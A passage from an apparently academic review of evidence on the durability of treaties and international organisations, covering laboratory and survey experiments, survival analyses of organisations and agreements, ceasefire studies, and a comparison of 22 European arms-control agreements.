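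Each group first set its target at the median of its members' proposals. Members then announced non-binding pledges and gave their chips in two stages, and everyone could see all the figures. In some groups, members also graded one another on the German school scale of 1 to 6, after the pledges, between the two stages of giving, or at the end. The grades did not affect payoffs.

Students in groups without review proposed an average target of about 79 chips. Proposals were about 13 chips higher when the review came right after the pledges or at the very end. Pledges were higher too, though the statistical evidence for this is weaker. Contributions increased most in groups with a review at the end, where they were 19 per cent higher, cutting the average risk of catastrophe from 84 to 62 per cent. But a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in nine, and the other two kinds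 of review had no statistically significant effect on contributions. With only nine or ten groups in each version, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

In the final review, players gave worse grades to those who had pledged a lot, because many of them had given much less than they pledged. But bad grades did little to restrain free riders, whom Barrett and Dannenberg defined as anyone who gave five or fewer chips in the first stage. Groups that raised at least 75 chips had 0.09 free riders on average, while groups that raised 50 or fewer had 1.66. One or two free riders were usually enough to spoil the result, because the other members then gave less.

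Review conferences have some advantages that this game excluded. Players could already see exactly what each member of their group gave, so the review added only an opinion, whereas a treaty review may also reveal facts. The students also played for money only once, but a state with a poor record will meet the same partners at the next conference. Barrett and Dannenberg concluded that countries should keep pledge and review but combine it with other measures.

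### Linkage can help or hurt

One such measure is issue linkage. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) reports a later experiment in which cooperation on trade depended on contributions to a public good. Trade is less vulnerable to free riding because a country can close its market to a partner that cheats, whereas it cannot exclude anyone from a stable climate.

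Their theory predicts that linkage creates, at best, a coordination game, in which each player does best by matching what the others do. Full cooperation can last, but so can a worse outcome, and there is no reliable way to ensure that players settle on the better one. In the laboratory, whether linkage helped or hurt depended on how much players stood to gain from trade compared with the public good.

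Negotiators put an existing relationship at risk when they tie it to a weapons treaty. If linkage fails, the parties may also lose trade that would have continued without it. The two-rival model left out this risk because its side benefit was a pure addition that only a cheat would lose.

### What laboratory players leave out

Some researchers have tried to make the setting more realistic. In *A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations*, Hofmann, Kyriacou and Schmidt (2022) had participants simulate international talks to test whether a common commitment, such as a uniform carbon price, produces more ambitious results than individual pledges. But even experienced student delegates do not report to a defence ministry or an intelligence agency, and the exercise ends with the conference.

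Laboratory games are much better at testing incentives than at testing institutions. They do not reproduce a secretariat that keeps the files when governments change, or an arms programme that a ministry hides from its own diplomats. An experiment lasting an hour or two also cannot show what happens over twenty years, as the officials who remember the crisis retire.

### Would voters defend a treaty?

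Survey experiments can test one possible domestic constituency, voters. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *Public support for withdrawal from international organizations*, ran four of them in the United States between 2018 and 2020. In one survey they explained that international organisations are useful but sometimes fall short, then asked whether the country should stay in such imperfect bodies. Sixty-five per cent of respondents preferred to stay. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that loss aversion and past investment make people reluctant to leave, but their experiments did not test this.

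Arguments for leaving could still move opinion. In one experiment, with 479 respondents in the main analysis, participants read about an economic organisation in which American efforts to improve trade had fallen short. Some also read a sentence in which analysts claimed that the organisation had reduced national security, worsened the harms of globalisation or cost too much. Support for withdrawal was 12 per cent without that sentence and 25 per cent with it. Because the sentence added a new accusation, framing alone may not explain the difference.

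A second experiment, with 1,854 respondents, compared reasons for leaving. A fictional presidential candidate boasted of having left NATO, the World Trade Organization and the World Meteorological Organization. Support for the policy rose by about 6 per cent when the candidate added that these bodies did not advance American interests. Approval also rose when the candidate gave a bureaucratic reason, that their headquarters needed to move. The national-interest reason did significantly better than the bureaucratic one on only one of four questions, so voters may partly be responding to hearing any reason at all.

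Respondents' views depended heavily on party. In the first of these experiments, 42 per cent of Republicans favoured withdrawal, compared with 4 per cent of Democrats. When 1,824 people chose between invented candidates, a promise to leave imperfect organisations gained a candidate about 5 points among Republicans and lost 6 to 10 among Democrats. Voters' attitudes are evidently a poor guide to when governments leave. By von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's count, Democratic administrations announced seven of the withdrawals that the United States carried out between 1945 and 2022, and Republican ones announced six.

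Good Authority's *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow* describes a survey experiment from January 2025, just before Donald Trump's second inauguration, and evidence from Argentina. When a leader signalled withdrawal, support for the Paris Agreement fell, especially among that leader's supporters. A government that wants to leave an agreement can therefore weaken opposition to leaving.

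Attitudes to a weapon may be harder to change than attitudes to the treaty that bans it. In *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, Herzog, Baron and Gibbons showed criticisms of the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons to 1,219 Americans. Official arguments about security and the treaty's institutional flaws increased opposition to its ban on possession the most, but had little effect on respondents' existing dislike of nuclear arms. Public fear of a technology may therefore not be enough to protect a treaty that restricts it.

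### Popular treaties that ended anyway

Polls measure opinion without testing what changes it, but they show that treaties can end despite broad public support. CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, found that two-thirds of Americans, including most Republicans, opposed leaving the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which the United States left in 2019. When New START expired, 91 per cent of Americans wanted caps on American and Russian arsenals, according to a poll reported in *What Do Americans Love More than Apple Pie* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that helped to commission the poll.

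Much of this support comes from people who know little about the treaties. Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf (2024), in *Americans support arms control talks with Russia and China*, surveyed 1,000 adults in 2023. Only 15 per cent said they knew what New START dealt with, and about half had never heard of it. After the survey explained the treaty, 94 per cent called it important. Smetana and colleagues warn that experts and politicians could easily change such views, particularly by raising fears that the other side will cheat.

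A few legislators may matter more than millions of mildly favourable voters. In *The Ratification Premium*, Kreps, Saunders and Schultz study such legislators with a formal model and a comparison of four US-Russian arms treaties. The researchers leave voters out of the model, noting that 83 per cent of Americans had heard little or nothing about New START just before the Senate voted on it.

In the model, a president who would like to cut arms anyway has trouble convincing senators that a treaty is safe, because such a president might sign even if the other side were likely to cheat. An endorsement from a well-informed, hawkish senator is more convincing, even when everyone knows the president gave concessions elsewhere to get it. Barack Obama, for example, won approval for New START by agreeing to a major modernisation of the nuclear arsenal. Such deals offset part of the restraint the treaty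 achieves. The model ends at ratification, so it cannot show whether these senators, or their successors, will still defend the treaty ten years later.

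## Statistical studies of treaty clauses and international organizations

Statistical studies can draw on a large number of real agreements between governments. By the mid-2010s, nearly 200,000 agreements and amendments registered with the United Nations were in force. But these studies again face the selection problem. Much of the best-known research also covers only why states choose particular clauses, not whether agreements with those clauses last longer. The studies that do measure survival mostly follow international organisations, because the end of an organisation is easier to date than the end of a treaty's influence.

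### Which clauses states choose

Most discussion of treaties concerns a few famous ones. To see what ordinary agreements look like, Koremenos took a random sample of 234 from the UN's treaty collection for *The Continent of International Law*. The sample covers economics, the environment, human rights and security.

The typical agreement in the sample has an end date and a withdrawal clause, but it has no escape clause and creates no intergovernmental body. More than 80 per cent of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones have an end date. By default, the law lets an agreement continue indefinitely, so negotiators must be adding these dates on purpose. Koremenos notes that this seems to contradict a common view among scholars that states make their promises believable by restricting their own future choices.

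Just over half of the agreements provide for monitoring, though in some of them states only report on themselves. Of the disarmament agreements, 63 per cent give an intergovernmental organisation a formal part in monitoring, compared with less than a quarter of other security agreements. Almost half of economic and human rights agreements contain formal penalties, but the share among security agreements is much lower. Negotiators on security seem readier to let an outside body report a breach than to fix the penalty in advance, which leaves the response to the injured states.

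Koremenos explains this variety by the problems that states are trying to solve. If they are unsure how an agreement will turn out, they limit its duration or leave themselves a way out. If each is tempted to cheat, they have a third party monitor compliance or settle disputes. An agreement on technical standards needs no penalties, because none of the parties gains by departing from a standard they have agreed on. Koremenos reports that statistical tests support these predictions.

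This is evidence about how states design treaties. Koremenos also argues that well-chosen clauses make cooperation more robust, but a pattern in what states choose can't show that. The better Koremenos's theory fits, the worse the selection problem becomes for studies of treaty survival, because if states choose clauses to suit the problems they face, it is hard to separate the effect of the clauses from the effect of those problems.

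*Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau 2010) also treats exit clauses, including the length of notice, as something states adjust to the problem they face. The link Helfer reports between long notice and the temptation to cheat belongs to this line of research, and it too concerns what states write into their agreements, not how long those agreements last.

*How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) notes that environmental treaties have grown in number but struggle to attract and keep enough members to meet their goals. It proposes that exit clauses, especially those with long notice periods, help treaties do both because they work as insurance. However, membership is a different outcome from treaty survival.

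### How to measure survival

Researchers who measure how long agreements last must account for those still in force when their data end. In a dataset that stops in 2012, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is still in force, although the United States left it in 2019. Dropping all such agreements would leave only those that had ended, while treating them as permanent would overstate how long agreements last.

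Survival analysis, which social scientists borrowed from medicine, avoids both mistakes by including each case for as long as it was observed. Most studies below use a version called the Cox proportional hazards model. The hazard is the risk that something that has lasted until now will end in the next short period, here usually a year. The model estimates how much a feature, such as a withdrawal clause, multiplies that risk, without assuming how the risk changes with age.

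The results are coefficients, where zero means that the feature makes no difference, a negative number means a lower risk, and a positive number means a higher risk. Raising e (about 2.72) to the power of the coefficient gives the multiple of the risk, so a coefficient of −0.69 means half the risk.

### Large secretariats and long lives

Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, applied this method to 150 international organisations between 1815 and 2014. They drew the sample at random from a list of 534, in proportion to region and policy field, then added a few prominent bodies, such as the UN and NATO, if they had not been drawn. They counted an organisation as alive while it had at least three member states, a secretariat with an address, and a full meeting at least once every ten years.

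By 2014, 89 of the 150 organizations still existed. Another 16 had been replaced by a successor, as the GATT was by the World Trade Organization, and 9 had merged into an existing body. The other 36 had ended without a replacement.

Debre and Dijkstra expected organisations to benefit from flexible rules, which might let them adapt to new circumstances, and from a large staff, which might help them resist pressure. They drew the line between small and large secretariats at 50 permanent employees, about the median. Small secretariats mostly arrange meetings, translate documents and give legal advice, while large ones usually have policy divisions as well.

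Staff size was the strongest predictor of an organisation's death. In a model that leaves out the other design features, organisations with more than 50 staff had about a tenth of the risk of similar ones with fewer (coefficient −2.31). In a fuller model that covers the whole period from 1815, they had about a quarter of the risk (coefficient −1.46).

If small organisations had a 1 per cent chance of dying each year, about 40 per cent of them would die within fifty years. The figure for large ones would then be about 5 per cent on the first estimate and 11 per cent on the second.

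The estimates are imprecise because only 36 organisations died, and only four of those were large. The standard errors imply a 95 per cent range of 2 to 46 per cent of the small organisations' risk for the first estimate, and 7 to 80 per cent for the second. The direction of the result is therefore much better established than its size.

Clauses that make an organisation flexible had no clear effect. The figures below come from a model covering 1945–2014 that includes all the design features at once, with the coefficients converted into multiples of the risk.

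| Feature | Risk of death compared with organisations without it | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 staff | 0.10 | 0.02 to 0.6 |
| Withdrawal or escape clause | 1.4 | 0.5 to 3.9 |
| Amendment procedure or expiry clause | 0.8 | 0.2 to 2.7 |
| Loosely defined mandate | 0.4 | 0.1 to 1.1 |

Debre and Dijkstra's estimates are too imprecise to show whether flexibility clauses affect an organisation's survival, though they conclude that the clauses have no effect. The range for withdrawal clauses runs from halving the risk of death to nearly quadrupling it. The estimates are imprecise partly because only about a quarter of the organisations lack amendment or withdrawal provisions, which leaves few to compare with the rest.

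The coding also puts expiry clauses and amendment procedures in the same category, although they can have opposite effects on a treaty that limits a weapon. If one helped and the other hurt, a combined measure might show no effect. Debre and Dijkstra add that scholars who code flexibility in a similar way have found that it matters for trade agreements. Organisations may simply differ from treaties in this respect.

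Majority voting was the exception. Organisations that allow it were at high risk of ending in their early years, but after roughly a decade they became more likely to survive than those that need consensus. Twelve of the 60 organisations with majority voting ceased to exist, at an average age of 15 years. Debre and Dijkstra suggest that voting coalitions take time to settle and then help to prevent deadlock. This finding may be relevant to adjustment procedures, which often depend on how many parties must agree to a change.

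### Why a large staff may not be the cause

Debre and Dijkstra suggest that staff, who have jobs and pensions to protect, could keep an organisation going by brokering compromises, finding new tasks or looking for other sources of money. When the United States stopped funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees in 2018, the agency lobbied other governments to increase their pledges and kept running. Many people thought the International Monetary Fund had outlived its usefulness before the 2008 financial crisis, and its staff then helped to find it a new role. These explanations and cases are illustrations, and the statistical model does not test any of them.

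The staff measure also has weaknesses. Debre and Dijkstra counted each organisation's staff only once, in the last year available. A declining organisation may lose employees before it closes, in which case a small staff would be a symptom of approaching closure. To check this, they consulted yearbooks going back to the 1950s. Nearly all the organisations had stayed on the same side of the 50-person line. Two had lost staff over time, and six had grown from small to large.

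Missing data are harder to dismiss, because exact staff numbers exist for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the other 50 failed. Where a written description gave no sign of a sizeable staff, Debre and Dijkstra coded the organisation as small. Short-lived organisations leave fewer records, so some may have been coded as small partly because they failed. That would exaggerate the benefit of a large secretariat.

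The most serious doubt is that powerful states, which pay for large staffs, may do so for organisations that they already value and intend to keep. Debre and Dijkstra acknowledge this argument but do not try to settle it, and claim only that secretariat size and survival are correlated. If the doubt is right, adding sixty officials to a treaty that its main members no longer want would do little to save it.

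An organization can also survive with a small staff. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which states coordinate export controls on arms and related technology, had 42 members and only 13 staff in Debre and Dijkstra's data.

Their results on replacement also refine Keohane's point that regimes are easier to maintain than to create. Organisations with stronger powers, such as settling disputes or enforcing rules, were about a fifth as likely as weaker ones to be replaced, but those powers did not significantly reduce the risk of being dissolved without a successor. Debre and Dijkstra had predicted this difference. The effort of building an institution discourages members who want a better one, because they would have to repeat it, but it matters less to members who want no institution at all. A government that no longer fears a weapon may well want none.

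### Organisations that exist but do little

How often international organisations die depends on what counts as death. In *Death of international organizations* (2018), Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that of 561 organisations that states founded between 1815 and 2005, 218 (39 per cent) had ceased to exist by 2015. Debre and Dijkstra count 36 deaths among 150 organisations, or 24 per cent. Most of the difference arises because Eilstrup-Sangiovanni also counts organisations that had successors. Adding replacements and mergers to Debre and Dijkstra's deaths raises their figure to 41 per cent.

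Security organisations died more often than average in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data, usually during geopolitical upheaval, and states tended not to replace them. Technical and scientific bodies were less likely to die, and often had successors when they did. Organisations with global membership outlived regional ones, and those with several broad functions outlived those with a narrow purpose. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni argues that a broad organisation can shift its activities when one of them loses support. This is discouraging for a treaty that covers a single weapon, since its staff have little other work to turn to.

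The two studies seem to disagree about the effect of war. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni finds that the deaths of organisations cluster around the world wars and decolonisation, while Debre and Dijkstra find no significant effect of war. But Debre and Dijkstra measured fighting between an organisation's own members, not the collapse of a whole political order. Three of the four large organisations that died in their sample (the League of Nations, the Rhineland Commission and the Soviet bloc's economic organisation, Comecon) did so after such a collapse or a comparable shock, so a large staff apparently gives little protection against events of that size.

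Survival is also a weak measure of whether an organisation works. The Arab Maghreb Union, a North African economic organisation, held no summit of heads of state for almost two decades after 1994 because its members were in conflict. A dataset that records only whether an organisation exists would count it as surviving throughout.

Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, tried to distinguish such cases from working organisations. The study covers 70 economic organisations, all of which commit their members to at least free trade with one another. Gray predicted how much the members of each would trade with one another from the size of their economies, the distance between them, and ties such as a common language or border. An organisation counted as alive in a given year if it met at least once and its members traded at least as much as predicted. It counted as a zombie if it kept up some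 activity but trade fell short of the prediction. It counted as dead if the standard yearbook of international organisations omitted it or listed it as inactive.

Across the years in the study, about 52 per cent of the organisations were alive, 38 per cent were zombies that survived only on paper, and 10 per cent were dead. Studies that count only deaths therefore miss the most common form of failure.

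Gray's explanation is the quality and independence of the secretariat. No one has measured the talent of international officials across dozens of organisations, so Gray used a substitute, the hardship pay that the US State Department gives its employees for living in the secretariat's host city. Gray assumed that good officials prefer pleasant and safe cities. Two African trade organisations shared many members, but one had its headquarters in Gaborone, where American diplomats received no hardship pay, and the other in Lusaka, where the rate rose from 10 per cent in 1997 to 20 per cent in 2007.

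Organisations in harder cities were more likely to be zombies or dead, and those whose officials had authority in practice were more likely to be alive. These patterns remained after Gray accounted for the members' wealth, conflicts between them and the similarity of their votes at the UN. The evidence linking officials' independence to death is firmer than the evidence linking it to zombie status, because the effect of independence was no longer statistically significant when Gray compared zombies with all other organisations.

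Hardship pay is a rough guide to staff quality, and it also reflects crime and poverty, which can hold back trade whatever the secretariat does. Caricom, the Caribbean trade organisation, gives the argument some independent support. A review of its secretariat in Georgetown, Guyana, reported that it had trouble filling senior posts and that young professionals left as soon as they had improved their CVs. Guyana had been relatively prosperous when the members chose it, so they are very unlikely to have picked Georgetown to make the organisation fail.

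Measuring output by trade would also miss the success of the Economic Community of West African States, which did little for trade but turned to security after 1990 and built what many regard as Africa's most effective peacekeeping system. Repeating the study for weapons treaties would require a different measure, such as inspections completed or stockpiles destroyed.

Gray's results suggest that a treaty's secretariat may need authority and able staff, not just a large staff, to keep the treaty from surviving only on paper. The results do not show that good officials can overcome a lack of political will, because governments that care about an organisation are also the ones most likely to let its staff act.

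### What happens when members leave

States announced more than 400 withdrawals from international organisations between 1913 and 2022. Commentators often fear that one departure will set off others until the organisation collapses. To test this, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas followed 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014 in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (2024). About a quarter of them (136) died, not counting those that merged or had successors. Debre and Dijkstra found a similar share in their smaller sample.

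Only about 13 per cent of withdrawals were followed, at any later date, by the organisation's death, and only 7 per cent of deaths came after a withdrawal. In about 40 per cent of cases, the state that left later rejoined.

The survival models also show no significant increase in an organisation's risk of death in the year after a withdrawal, whether one member left or several did. The best estimate is that a withdrawal multiplies the risk by about 1.6, but the uncertainty is again wide, with a 95 per cent range from 0.4 to more than 6. The study rules out the idea that organisations usually collapse when a member leaves, but it does not show that leaving is harmless.

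The risk that an organisation would die appeared to be about five times as high when a founding member left, with a range from 1.4 to 20. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that founders give an organisation legitimacy and a sense of purpose, but they warn that a founder's exit may be a symptom of existing trouble.

The International Tin Council, which tried to hold up the price of tin, shows how hard it is to separate the effect of an expiry date from that of the market. Its treaty expired in 1982, and the United States and Brazil, both founders, did not sign the next one. New technology had already reduced demand for tin, and producers outside the council were selling too much. By 1985 the council could no longer support the price, and it ended in 1990. The expiry date made it easy for two dissatisfied members to leave, but an indefinite treaty would have faced the same market.

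The departure of an economically powerful member was associated with a lower risk of the organisation's death, contrary to what one might expect. The coefficient is −36.99, which taken literally would mean that almost no risk remained. Models usually produce such extreme numbers when none of the relevant cases ended within the period that counts, here a single year, so the coefficient cannot be used to judge the size of the effect. The raw counts are more informative. Of the 51 organisations that lost a powerful member, only five eventually died.

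Some of these organisations changed in response to losing a powerful member. When the United States left the UN's industrial development agency in 1996, the agency lost a quarter of its budget. It cut staff and reorganised, and Britain and Germany decided to stay because of the reforms. The United States later rejoined six of the 12 organisations it left between 1919 and 2011, and none of the 12 shut down.

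The exceptions tend to be organisations that needed one particular member. The International Bauxite Association, a group of countries that produced aluminium ore, dissolved after Australia left. Australia mined about 30 per cent of the world's bauxite, and the association had little influence without it. A treaty that limits a dangerous technology often depends on particular members in the same way, because only a few states can build the technology and the treaty needs all of them.

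An organisation's survival does not guarantee its members' restraint. Japan announced in 2018 that it would leave the International Whaling Commission. The commission still exists, but its ban on commercial whaling no longer bound the country once Japan left, so the commission's survival did little to protect whales in Japanese waters. Because an international organisation must have at least three members, these data also exclude treaties between two rivals, which end when either party leaves.

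Leaving can harm a state even when the organisation survives. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas cite research by Schmidt, who found that states that quit treaties get a reputation for inconsistency, and that other members then ratify fewer treaties with them for a time. Ahlström, by contrast, judges that neither the United States nor North Korea suffered for leaving its arms treaty. Both can be right, since the average harm across many treaties may be too small to deter a state that believes its security is at stake.

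### Does Senate approval make agreements last?

American presidents can make international agreements in two ways, which allows a comparison that is rare elsewhere. A treaty, in the constitutional sense, needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. An executive agreement needs only simple majorities in both houses of Congress, which usually give permission in advance through a general law. On some matters, the president can act alone. International law treats all of these agreements as equally binding.

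If support at home helps agreements to last, those with Senate approval should outlive the others. In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Nyarko tested this with 7,966 agreements from the State Department's official list, concluded between 1982 and 2012. Only 5 per cent were treaties, the form that requires Senate approval. About a fifth of all the agreements had ended by 2012, after an average of 7.3 years.

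Nyarko estimated that a typical agreement from 1982 had a 15 per cent chance of ending by 2012 if it was a treaty and a 50 per cent chance if it was an executive agreement. Treaties still lasted longer after he accounted for the subject, the partner country, the president and the strength of the president's party in the Senate. They also lasted longer when he left out the shortest-lived tenth of the agreements, to check whether a few that presidents had made on their own authority explained the result.

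The "typical" agreement is a hypothetical one that combines the most common value for each characteristic in the model, which makes it a defence agreement with Mexico from the Reagan years. Only 1 per cent of defence agreements were treaties, so the 15 per cent figure relies heavily on how treaties on other subjects fared, such as extradition, where 94 per cent of agreements were treaties. An extradition treaty is useful to both sides year after year, and neither gains a military lead by leaving it.

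Nyarko's data also don't distinguish agreements that a party abandoned from those that expired on schedule. Both count as ended once they drop off the State Department's list. START I, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, counts as ended because it reached its expiry date in 2009. If presidents use executive agreements for projects they expect to finish in a few years, many of the "failures" will be agreements that did what the parties intended.

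Nyarko similarly thinks that presidents go to the trouble of winning a two-thirds Senate vote only when they are serious about a promise, and that other governments read the choice as a signal. Earlier research by Martin, which he discusses, found that presidents were more likely to choose the treaty form when the relationship with the other country was more valuable. Senators can also insist on a treaty. Presidents originally intended SALT II and a later nuclear reduction agreement with Russia as executive agreements, but switched to the treaty form under pressure from the Senate.

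If the treaty form is a signal, it should be more informative when approval is harder to get. Nyarko therefore compared periods of weaker and stronger Senate support for the president. The risk for treaties was about 27 per cent of that for executive agreements when support was weak, and about 31 per cent when it was strong. The difference is in the direction he predicted but small. He calls the evidence preliminary because the Senate was closely divided for most of the period, and no president could have passed a treaty without votes from the other party.

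Senate approval may itself help agreements last. An agreement that two-thirds of the Senate has approved usually has supporters in both parties, and some of them may defend it after the White House changes hands. Seeking approval would then build domestic support, which would give negotiators a reason to do it even when they could avoid it. Nyarko's data cannot separate this explanation from his own. If his is right, requiring Senate approval for every agreement would not make agreements last longer, because presidents would have to use the same form for promises they meant to keep and those they did not.

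## Comparisons of agreements between military rivals

Most of the agreements in those statistical studies are between states that do not expect to fight each other. The German political foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung (2025) notes that arms control is unnecessary between friends and may be impossible between some enemies. Treaties on dangerous technology fall between these cases, so the most relevant evidence comes from agreements between adversaries. There are few of these, which limits statistical analysis, but researchers can examine each one closely.

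### Ceasefires after wars between states

A ceasefire resembles a treaty prompted by a crisis. Two governments that distrust each other promise not to do something each could do, and the horror that drove them to agree fades once the fighting stops. In *Scraps of Paper?*, Fortna (2003) studied 48 ceasefires in interstate wars that ended between 1946 and 1997 to learn why some ceasefires collapse within days while others hold for years.

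Fortna used survival analysis to study how long peace lasted before the former enemies fought another war. Because peace is more likely to fail after some wars than others, whatever the parties sign, *Scraps of Paper?* controls for how decisive the victory was, how deadly the war was, the relative strength of the two sides and other factors. With these controls, peace lasted longer where the agreement was stronger.

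Charap, Haberman and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Designing a Ceasefire in the Russia-Ukraine War*, set out Fortna's results for each measure:

| Measure | What happened to the peace |
|---|---|
| Full demilitarised zone | It almost always lasted where at least 2 km separated the armies, as between El Salvador and Honduras after 1969 |
| Partial demilitarised zone | It broke down in every case, as between India and Pakistan after 1965, when some troops were less than 30 yards apart |
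| Peacekeepers | It lasted longer, unless war had already broken out while the same mission was in place |
| Guarantee by an outside power | It seems to have lasted longer, but there are very few cases |
| Joint commission of the two sides | It lasted longer, as after Honduras and El Salvador set up a border commission in 1980 |
| Continuing mediation by outsiders | The risk of another war was higher |
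| Withdrawal to the pre-war lines | It was unstable, as between Israel and Egypt after 1956 |
| Withdrawal behind the pre-war lines | It lasted in every case, as after China pulled back a further 20 km from India in 1962 |
| Confidence-building measures, such as rules on military activities that cause alarm | There is too little evidence, since only about a quarter of the agreements had any |

Like fast verification in the two-rival model, a wide demilitarised zone shortens the attacker's lead, because the defender gets some warning when troops have to cross 2 km of empty ground. The zone also makes accidental clashes less likely. A joint commission gives a government that suspects a breach an alternative to military retaliation.

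In a 2025 Good Authority article, Fortna wrote that peacekeeping can reduce the risk of another war by 80 per cent. That figure does not separate wars between states from civil wars, and great powers rarely accept peacekeepers in their own conflicts.

### Hard cases and conflicting results

Selection could explain these results if only governments that already wanted peace signed strong agreements. Fortna checked for this in *Peace Time*, the 2004 book that extends the study, and found that states usually put more effort into an agreement when peace looked hardest to keep. If so, a simple comparison would understate the benefit of strong agreements, which makes the results more convincing.

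The same pattern may explain why continued mediation is associated with a higher risk of war. Mediators probably stay longest where peace is most fragile, so the mediation itself may not raise the risk. The controls also cannot measure what leaders privately intended when they signed.

Charap and colleagues report that other researchers have reached different conclusions. Nigel Lo, Barry Hashimoto and Dan Reiter expanded the data to 188 ceasefires between 1914 and 2001, and found that an agreement's overall strength, measured as a single score, had no effect on how long peace lasted. But on-site verification and aerial surveillance did have a statistically significant effect. A single score can hide the effect of a useful measure by combining it with useless ones, but testing many measures separately will make a few seem to work by chance.

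In Michaela Mattes's study of 125 territorial disputes between 1919 and 1995, demilitarised zones and inspections by the rival claimants both appeared to help, which gives the individual measures some independent support. Two separate datasets therefore suggest that inspections help, though Fortna had too few cases to judge them.

Suzanne Werner and Amy Yuen used Fortna's own data to make a different objection. They argue that a government will return to war, whatever the agreement provides, if it believes fighting would bring better terms. Ceasefires imposed by outside powers are especially fragile, because the terms may not match what either army expected to win or lose, and the outside pressure usually weakens over time. A weapons treaty that one party signs mainly to satisfy a powerful ally could be fragile for the same reasons.

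Fortna also observes that ceasefires generally become sturdier with age. This may be only because the weak ones fail first, so it does not necessarily contradict the idea that restraint decays as memories fade. Suppose half of all ceasefires have a 50 per cent chance of failing each year and the other half have a 2 per cent chance. The average risk is 26 per cent in the first year. By the fourth, it has fallen to about 8 per cent because most of the weak ceasefires have already failed, although no individual ceasefire has become safer.

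These studies measure peace, not restraint in building weapons. Two states can observe a ceasefire for decades while both rearm, so researchers have to compare arms treaties to learn whether limits on weapons last.

### Twenty-two European agreements

*Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe* (Lippert, 2025) compares 22 agreements between European rivals since the First World War. Nearly all limit conventional (non-nuclear) forces, such as troops, ships and tanks.

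Because 22 cases are too few for most statistics, Lippert uses qualitative comparative analysis. This method sorts the cases by their combination of features and looks for combinations that regularly come with success or failure, rather than estimating the average effect of each feature. It allows for a feature to matter only when another is present, and for several combinations to lead to the same result.

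Lippert considers four features of each agreement: whether the parties included rival great powers, and whether it set national limits on forces, demilitarised a particular area, or delegated authority to an outside body. Each agreement also has a success score from 0 to 1, based on how long it lasted, whether it still operates, and whether the parties went to war and why. Thirteen agreements score 1, four score 0 and five fall in between.

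The clearest route to failure combines a great-power rivalry with national limits, no demilitarised area and no delegation. Four agreements fit this description:

| Agreement | Success score | Failure score |
|---|---|---|
| London naval treaties, 1930 and 1936 | 0 | 1 |
| Anglo-German naval agreement, 1935 | 0 | 1 |
| Treaty on intermediate-range missiles (INF), 1987 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), 1990 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

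Consistency and coverage measure how well this combination explains failure. Consistency is how reliably the combination comes with failure, here the average failure score of the four agreements, 0.75. Coverage is the share of failure in the whole set that the combination accounts for. The four failure scores add up to 3.0, out of 6.8 for all 22 agreements, so coverage is 0.44 and more than half of the failure has other explanations.

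Demilitarised places did much better. Norway's Svalbard archipelago, Finland's Åland Islands and the Turkish Straits, which two successive conventions covered, all score 1 despite great-power rivalry and little or no delegation. A state often doesn't need forces in such a place as long as its rival has none there. Two other combinations, both with delegation and without great-power rivals, also led to success, as in Cyprus and Northern Ireland. All three combinations have a consistency of 1 and together cover 53 per cent of the success in the set.

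Simple counts from Lippert's scores show the same pattern:

| Type of agreement | Number | Fully successful |
|---|---|---|
| Rival great powers, national limits | 8 | 2 |
| Rival great powers, no national limits | 7 | 6 |
| Delegation to an outside body | 10 | 8 |
| Little or no delegation | 12 | 5 |

Svalbard and Åland were never central to the balance of power, whereas the naval treaties limited the ships on which empires depended. Giving up less is easier to sustain, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued about shallow treaties, so it would be a mistake to conclude that negotiators should demilitarise islands instead of limiting arsenals. Lippert acknowledges that great powers compete over too wide an area for one demilitarised place to reduce their rivalry much. Demilitarisation also does not always last. Agreements between Finland and its much stronger Soviet neighbour in 1920 and 1940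 relied on demilitarisation without delegation too, and they form the second route to failure.

The evidence on delegation includes no case in which rival great powers of similar strength freely accepted numerical limits and let an independent body oversee them. Only two cases combine rival great powers, national limits and a strong outside body, and both are sets of peace terms that the victors imposed after a world war. The lack of such a body may have contributed to the failure of the London and CFE treaties, or the great powers may have refused to create one because they trusted each other too little for any treaty to last.

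### How much depends on the scoring

With so few cases, a single score can change the result. The INF Treaty, which was in force for three decades, belongs to the main route to failure even though its score of 0.6 puts it closer to success. If its score were 0.8, the route's consistency would fall from 0.75 to 0.70. Lippert did not accept another combination with a consistency of 0.71 as a route to success, so by that standard the main route to failure would not qualify either.

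Some of the successes are also open to question:

- The Straits count as two successes. The 1923 Lausanne convention lasted only 13 years before the Montreux Convention replaced it, and Montreux let Turkey put troops back into the zone that Lausanne had demilitarised.
- The settlements after the Second World War score 1, but Lippert says they succeeded mostly for reasons unrelated to arms control.
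- The 2008 ceasefire plan for Georgia scores 1 while Russia holds the territory it wanted. The agreement may be stable because the stronger side is satisfied.

Georgia also belongs to a group of three agreements with identical features but different outcomes. The others are the 1999 agreement on Kosovo and the Minsk agreements, which were meant to end the fighting in eastern Ukraine after 2014. All three had a demilitarised area, an outside body and a rivalry between Russia and the West, and none set national limits. Kosovo and Georgia count as full successes and Minsk as a complete failure. Lippert suggests that the outcomes differed because Ukraine mattered more to Russia.

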